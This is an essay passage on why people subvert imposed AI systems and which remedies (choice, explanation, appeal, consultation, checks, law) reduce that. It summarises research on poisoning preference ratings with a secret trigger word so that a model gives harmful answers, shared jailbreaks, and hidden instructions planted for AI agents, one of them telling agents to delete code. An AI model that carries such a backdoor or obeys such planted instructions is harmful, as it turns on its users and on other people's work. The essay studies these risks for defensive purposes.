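Dishonest ratings could do damage without any such access. In 2023 the computer scientists Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested what would happen if some raters preferred harmful answers whenever a question contained a secret word. The model learned to give harmful answers to those questions, but only if at least about 5% of the ratings were dishonest. If 50,000 contractors each did the same amount of work, about 2,500 of them would have to cooperate. Resentful raters acting separately would be unlikely to choose the same secret word, but a small group might succeed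 if it supplied most of the ratings for one narrow subject.

Convenience is probably a more common reason for bad data. Also in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on one summarising task had used a language model to do it. The workers were paid per task, so they gained by finishing sooner. An employer who found such work in its training data would be wrong to conclude that its workers were angry.

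### Employees with a grievance

Many companies rely on employees to check AI's work and assume that those employees want the AI to succeed. Studies of computer abuse (the deliberate misuse of an employer's computers or data) suggest that a serious grievance can turn a trusted employee into an attacker.

In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme published a study of 49 people who had sabotaged their current or former employers' computer systems. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the cases. More than half the saboteurs had already left the organisation, and many could still get into its systems. The study included only cases where sabotage had occurred, so the figures don't measure how likely an aggrieved employee is to commit it, though most surely don't.

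In a 2018 study, Robert Willison, Merrill Warkentin and Allen Johnston asked employees about hypothetical workplace situations and found that unfair procedures could make people more inclined to abuse their employer's computers. How strongly they reacted depended on the excuses available and how certain punishment seemed. This supports the argument's second premise and is consistent with both moral disengagement and deterrence. But people may be more willing to retaliate in a questionnaire than at work, where they could lose their jobs.

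In a 2011 study by Clay Posey and colleagues, employees who felt that monitoring invaded their privacy were more likely to think their employer unjust, and those who thought so reported more computer abuse. As with other surveys of monitoring, it is unclear whether the monitoring or the abuse came first.

These findings complicate the usual defences against insiders. OpenAI screens its staff and monitors for unusual activity. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. Such monitoring could provoke some people and deter others, as it seems to have done in other workplaces. Anthropic's staff can also report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, choose who receives the report, and expect protection from retaliation. James Scott's work suggests that this process should make secret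 sabotage less likely if staff trust it.

There are few insiders, but each may have a much better chance of success than an outsider. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, partly because few employees were capable of stealing a model. It also argued that the relevant danger came from many people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through a shared jailbreak than through theft. This argument is reasonable for harm that requires many users, but it would be a poor one for harm that a single employee could cause alone. For more powerful models, Anthropic now recommends that developers protect against malicious staff at every level, including the chief executive.

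The studies of computer abuse mostly concern people who take, alter or destroy something. An employee who supervises AI can do harm just by approving an answer they know is wrong. The employer would find this very hard to tell from tiredness or too much trust in the AI.

An employer could adapt the test for spoiled training data by hiding known errors in the AI's work and in similar work by people, then comparing how often employees let each kind through. Employees who wanted the AI to fail would be more likely to let its errors through, but so would those who trusted it too much. The employer would therefore also need to know what employees thought of the AI. If the gap were largest among those who thought it was useless, misplaced trust could not explain it.

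### Determined attackers

A security engineer could accept all of this and still think that resentment hardly matters, because the people who do the gravest harm have strong reasons of their own. Treating users with courtesy, for example by consulting them before changing a chatbot, would not stop these people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, those responsible included spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda.

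The engineer could add that good security design already allows for the worst case. A safeguard that can withstand months of attack by a well-funded team can also withstand an annoyed subscriber's efforts over an evening. If each attacker has only a one in ten billion chance of success, the chance that any of 10,000 attackers succeeds is about one in a million, and ten times as many attackers would still be little cause for concern. NIST also advises developers to leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk they will accept. A twofold margin would easily cover an increase as large as the one in Greenberg's factories, whatever caused it.

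For the most dangerous uses of AI, this reply is largely right. A developer that wants to prevent biological attacks should spend its money on stronger filters and faster repairs before worrying about how users feel. Anthropic's list of culprits includes politically motivated individuals, but their quarrel may have been with a government or an opponent rather than with AI.

The reply is weaker where determined attackers benefit from what other people do. A weapon-maker can use a jailbreak that an angry subscriber published, and is harder to spot among 10,000 flagged accounts than among 1,000. If a developer has planned for too few attackers, assuming that each one is highly skilled doesn't help with either problem. AI may also enable people who were willing to do harm but lacked the skill. Anthropic observes that attackers who use AI can work faster and reach more targets with fewer resources.

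Assuming the worst about insiders is also difficult, because an employer that treated every employee as a saboteur couldn't let any of them do their jobs. It has to trust most of its staff with something, and an employee with a grievance can abuse that trust.

Finally, most imposed systems never get this kind of protection. Employers won't defend a résumé screener against a hostile state, and a town can't guard every camera. The people who attack these systems are mostly applicants, customers and residents with modest skills and aims. Each does limited damage, so the total damage depends heavily on how many people try.

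## Whether consent, explanation and a way out reduce subversion

An operator who wants fewer people to attack an AI system could make it optional, offer a human alternative, explain it, let people appeal, give them a say in its design or limit what it is used for. Most of these measures can make people think better of a system. Few studies have checked whether people then do less to subvert it, and most of those studies concern factories, shops or social media rather than imposed AI.

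### Choice and control

The best-known experiments on giving people control over an algorithm measured whether people used it, not whether they sabotaged it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own judgment and an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result.

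Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a similar test with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus of up to £5. Among those who would have to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Some participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day, but this made only a small and statistically insignificant difference, so being able to adjust the predictions seems to have increased use of the model more than an explanation did.

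Anyone who disliked the model could ignore it, so people had little reason to make it fail. The experiments therefore show that control reduces avoidance, but not how it affects people who have to use a tool. Control could even help a saboteur, since an employee who can adjust every forecast can make them all worse. A limit like the one in this experiment keeps most of the benefit and caps the damage at 50 bicycles per prediction.

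Employees may also ignore an algorithm for reasons unrelated to control. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm* (Kawaguchi) describes an experiment at a Japanese vending-machine business, where workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock. They became more willing once the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. But according to HKUST (2022), the workers said they had ignored the advice mainly because following it meant more work. Consulting them without reducing that extra work would not have addressed the main reason they gave.

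Making a system optional should reduce subversion because the people who hate it most will leave. But it also lets cheats pick whichever check is easier to fool, as happened in Zurich, where the students who had claimed the most wins preferred to report to a machine. The alternative therefore has to be about as hard to cheat as the AI.

### A human instead of a machine

The study of forced self-service found that having an employee as a fallback offset customers' dislike of the machine, but it didn't measure cheating. Evidence from Reddit suggests that people don't always behave better when a human is in charge. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which moderators removed something a user had posted. Users complied more when the removal notice came from a bot than when it came from a moderator's personal account or a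 team's shared account.

This is weaker evidence for bots than it looks. Bots may handle the simpler violations, and Zhou and colleagues identified bots only by their usernames. They also counted users as compliant if they kept posting and moderators seldom had to act against them again, which would include users who had learned to evade the moderators.

### Explanation and appeal

The closest thing to a direct test of persuasion comes from Facebook. Some users whose posts had been removed for breaking the company's rules were randomly chosen to receive a message stressing that its enforcement was fair. They were less likely to break the rules again than those who received no message. This supports the argument's second premise, because only the message differed between the two groups.

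The message may also have reminded people that Facebook was watching, so a neutral message would have been a better comparison than no message. Posting another banned comment is also not an attack on the moderation system. But the experiment measured behavior, which most research on explanations does not.

Similarly, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to break the rules later. But Zhou and colleagues found that fuller explanations, though associated with less resistance in routine cases, could backfire for serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of language and circumstances they tested remained significant after they allowed for chance, so a company would be unwise to base its messages on these results.

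The evidence for appeals is weaker. In a 2020 experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios showed people several ways of appealing against a social media company's decision. None made people feel more in control or see the decision as fairer than having no appeal did. Appeals can still reduce evasion by correcting mistakes. If an age check wrongly turns away an adult, fixing the error within an hour means they no longer need a VPN to get around it.

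### A say in the design

A much older experiment found large effects from letting workers help plan a change. In 1948 Lester Coch and John French reported on an American pyjama factory that often altered how its staff did their jobs. Managers told one group about a change and its new piece rate, while other groups helped plan theirs. In the first group, workers deliberately held back production and 17% quit within 40 days. Nobody quit in the groups that helped plan, and their output recovered faster. When the remaining members of the first group later helped plan another change, their output recovered quickly too, so their earlier resistance was not simply a result of their being more difficult people.

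These were small groups doing different jobs. French and two colleagues tried participation again at a Norwegian shoe factory and reported in 1960 that it had no clear effect on output, perhaps because the workers had a say only in fairly minor matters.

Which decisions workers have a say in may matter more than whether they are consulted at all. In a 2025 review of 63 papers on resistance to digital technology at work, Cieslak and Valor Martínez traced the resistance to workers' sense that their jobs are vulnerable. If they are right, letting staff choose a chatbot's features will do little to reduce resistance while management alone decides how many staff the chatbot will replace. However, the review covers all kinds of resistance, and much of that is avoidance rather than subversion.

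Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Is This Really Kneaded*, tested what happens when an employer acts on complaints. A German bakery chain with 145 stores made staff fill in many checklists, even on whether they had smiled at customers. After surveying staff and managers, the firm dropped two of the most disliked checklists in a random half of its stores. Sales rose by 2.7%, and workers' trust and commitment improved. Losses from theft and wasted food did not increase.

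The trial didn't involve AI, and it can't show whether theft stayed level because the checklists had never prevented any or because happier staff stole less. It does show that an employer can remove resented monitoring without paying for it in misconduct. Friebel and colleagues express the gain from dropping a checklist as

gain = *c* + *θ* − *m*·*p*·*k*

Here *c* is the cost of filling in the checklist and *θ* is the harm done by resentment. The last term is the checklist's value, which is the chance *p* that a problem occurs, times the problem's cost *k*, times the chance *m* that the checklist solves it. Suppose a store has a 10% chance each week of a €500 problem, and the checklist solves such problems half the time. The checklist is then worth €25 a week. If filling it in takes €15 of staff time a week, dropping it saves money only if resentment costs the store more than €10 a week.

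After the checklists were dropped, sales rose by 5% in the stores where regional managers had predicted before the trial that this would help, and not at all in the others. The firm later abolished one checklist everywhere but brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate their work. Limiting the purpose of an AI tool could work the same way, by keeping the parts that help people do their jobs and dropping those that only monitor them. Existing research on the effects of purpose mostly measures attitudes and intentions to quit.

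### Telling people what to fake

If an operator explains how a system decides, people may find it fairer, but they may also find it easier to game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours applicants with many books at home, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody will read.

The model is a game in which the operator publishes a rule, then each applicant decides whether to change what the operator sees. An applicant's payoff is 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected will fake whatever is needed for acceptance if the burden of doing so is less than 2.

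Suppose that 100 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that those above 60 are qualified, and that each faked point takes 0.1 units of effort. Faking is then worthwhile for anyone less than 20 points short of the pass mark. If the operator publishes a pass mark of 60, everyone with a true score above 40 can pass, including 20 unqualified people. If the operator raises the mark to 80 to allow for faking, only people with true scores above 60 will find it worthwhile to reach. The table shows how many wrong decisions result.

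| Who fakes when it pays | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 70 | Pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Half of applicants | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Hardt and colleagues assume the top row, in which everyone fakes when it pays. The higher mark then produces no mistakes, though qualified people with scores between 60 and 80 have to cheat to get in. If half of applicants are honest, raising the mark doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. It keeps out unqualified cheats but rejects as many qualified honest people, who then have a grievance and a reason to cheat next time.

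Secrecy can reduce mistakes more than explanation does in this example. If 30% of applicants are willing to fake, a published mark of 60 leads to 6 mistakes. If hiding the mark made half of the fakes fail, there would be 3. To match that with a published mark, an explanation would have to cut the share willing to fake to 15%. In the factories Greenberg studied, the theft rate was 36% lower where managers fully explained the pay cut. A similar reduction here would leave about 19% of applicants willing to fake and result in nearly 4 mistakes.

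But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is hard to maintain, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. If that happens, the operator faces gaming as well as resentment. Job seekers in the University of Georgia study also exaggerated less once they knew what the AI would assess, so the model's assumption that information only helps cheats can be wrong.

Operators can often explain a system without making it easier to cheat, since most of the information that makes it seem legitimate is no use to a cheat. An employer can keep the pass mark secret and still say why it uses a screener, what data the screener reads and who reviews its mistakes. It can also publish criteria that are hard to fake and worth meeting, such as passing a test of the skill the job needs.

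Better mathematics won't easily remove the problem. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn nearly optimal rules when the effort or expense of faking has a simple structure. For the general case, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve.

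### Checks and penalties

An operator can also publish its rule and check whether people told the truth. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who falls just short of qualifying for a loan. The applicant loses 0.6 by earning a credential, 0.3 by inflating their income, or 0.2 by inflating their assets. Getting caught leaves them 2 worse off than getting the loan.

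| Chance of getting caught | Cost of inflating assets | Cost of inflating income | Cost of earning the credential | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.6 | Inflating assets |
| 40% | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.6 | Earning the credential |

A 20% chance of getting caught would have been enough to deter applicants from inflating their assets, because doing so would then cost 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the same as the honest route. Checking more applications than that would deter nobody else and lead to more false accusations. If checks catch every fake but also wrongly flag 1% of the honest applicants checked, a lender with 10,000 honest applicants would falsely accuse 20 of them by checking a fifth of applications, and 40 by checking two-fifths.

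Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss, so a 10% chance of losing 4 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2. Checks cost money, so a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a planner who counts this harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. An employer that permanently bans every applicant its software accuses has chosen the kind of harsh penalty that such a firm prefers.

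Their model leaves out resentment, so it can't show whether punishment makes later cheating more likely. Evidence from Facebook suggests that enforcement works despite any resentment it causes. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that users broke fewer rules after the company's software deleted their comments, while hiding comments had no significant effect. They also posted less, which may explain some of the improvement. Anyone who moved to another site or switched to coded language would also appear to break fewer rules.

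Checks are the better remedy when people cheat for gain, the offence is clear and the checks rarely accuse the innocent. They do little to stop someone who wants the system to fail and doesn't mind getting caught. Punishment also can't fix a bad measure of work, such as the typing-based pay that led Kraemer to generate pointless clicks.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require some of these remedies, though few give people a right to refuse an AI system. The table shows the legal position as of early December 2026.

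| Rule | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Notice to workers and to people subject to certain AI decisions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Explanation, human review and limits on data about platform workers | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Notice and a bias audit for automated hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 |
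| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, and usually a right to opt out or appeal to a human | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A human in customer service on request | Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 |
| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Disclosure of AI, and a human on request | Bill only |

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule that employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include most AI for recruiting and assessing staff. The rule doesn't require employers to ask permission, although *Recital 92* of the Act leaves in place any duty to consult workers under other laws.

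The European Union postponed the rule in 2026, and the rule will cover systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs a screener before then may never have to notify anyone under Article 26. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

The Platform Work Directive goes further. It will require platforms that manage people through an app to explain important automated decisions, have a person review them on request, and stop processing data about workers' emotions or private conversations. New York's law is weaker because employers must tell candidates how to ask for an alternative to the automated tool but needn't provide one.

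Spain's law covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, as well as large companies in other sectors. The text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, refers to an obligation to have a real person serve customers who ask for one. Its preamble mentions six months to adapt, but KPMG (2026) puts the period at twelve months from 28 December 2025.

The American bill would let customers ask for a transfer to a human in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action since the bill went to committee in July 2025. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

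Spain's deadline is a chance to test whether a way out reduces cheating. A company that starts letting customers reach a person only in Spain could compare false refund claims there and in Portugal, before and after the change. If claims fell only in Spain, the company would need to check that its new staff weren't just better at spotting lies.

### The appearance of fairness

Operators may find it easier to appear fair than to make their procedures fair. In the Facebook experiment, a message about fair procedures reduced rule-breaking without any change to the procedures. That is harmless if the message was true, but a false one might have worked just as well for a time, and a researcher who only counted violations could not have told whether the message was true.

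A fall in subversion is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair. Better evidence would be a concession by the operator, such as the two checklists the bakery chain gave up. An employer could publish how many appeals succeeded and what it changed after consulting staff. If 500 people appeal and none succeeds, either the system is very accurate or the appeals aren't being read, and an outside reviewer could find out which by rechecking a random sample of 50.

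### When resistance is justified

Reducing subversion is the wrong aim if the system shouldn't be there. In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend one kind of covert resistance, in which people add misleading information to their data to interfere with surveillance. For example, TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create, sends random searches so that a search company can't easily tell which ones the user meant.

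Brunton and Nissenbaum base their case for obfuscation on an imbalance of power. People often can't refuse to hand over their data, don't know what companies do with it and can't bargain over the terms. The two accept that obfuscation can be dishonest or wasteful, may shift the burden onto other people, and can spoil data that would have done some good. They think whether it is justified depends on the user's aim and on whether a less harmful method would work.

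The best argument against covert resistance is that it communicates objections poorly. An employer who finds false data can't tell whether a worker objects to the system, wants money or made a mistake, and may respond with more surveillance. Covert resistance also gives nobody a chance to challenge the saboteur's belief that the system is illegitimate, which may be wrong. Open protest avoids both problems. Brady O'Rourke's sign in front of a Flock camera, for example, makes clear what he objects to.

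But people can lose their jobs for protesting openly. An employer who punishes complaints has little standing to condemn workers who resist in secret, and will hear about fewer of the system's faults.

Harm to other people also matters. Kraemer's clicks recovered wages for work she had done and harmed hardly anyone. An applicant's hidden text may take an interview from an honest rival. Johannes Link's hidden instruction to delete code was harder still to defend, because it threatened other programmers' work when he could have banned AI agents openly.

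Even unjustified sabotage can point to a real fault. If many employees game the same measure, their employer should find out what is wrong with the measure as well as who is cheating.

### Questions to answer before making a system compulsory

1. Does everyone have to use it? If 95% of people would choose it anyway, compulsion mainly adds the 5% who are most likely to resent it.
2. What could someone gain by fooling it? If the gain would tempt people who think the system is fair, explanations won't protect it.
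3. What will we never use it for, and who outside management can check?
4. Which decisions can the people affected still change? Asking for their views after signing the contract is not consultation.
5. Can we explain our reasons without telling people what to fake?
6. Who can overturn a wrong decision, and how long will that take?
7. How much checking is enough to deter cheats, and how many honest people will it accuse?
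8. Can people object openly without risking their job, their application or their service?
9. How often do people already try to cheat the present arrangement? Without a count from before the launch, preferably at several sites that will get the system at different times, nobody will be able to tell whether imposing it made things worse.
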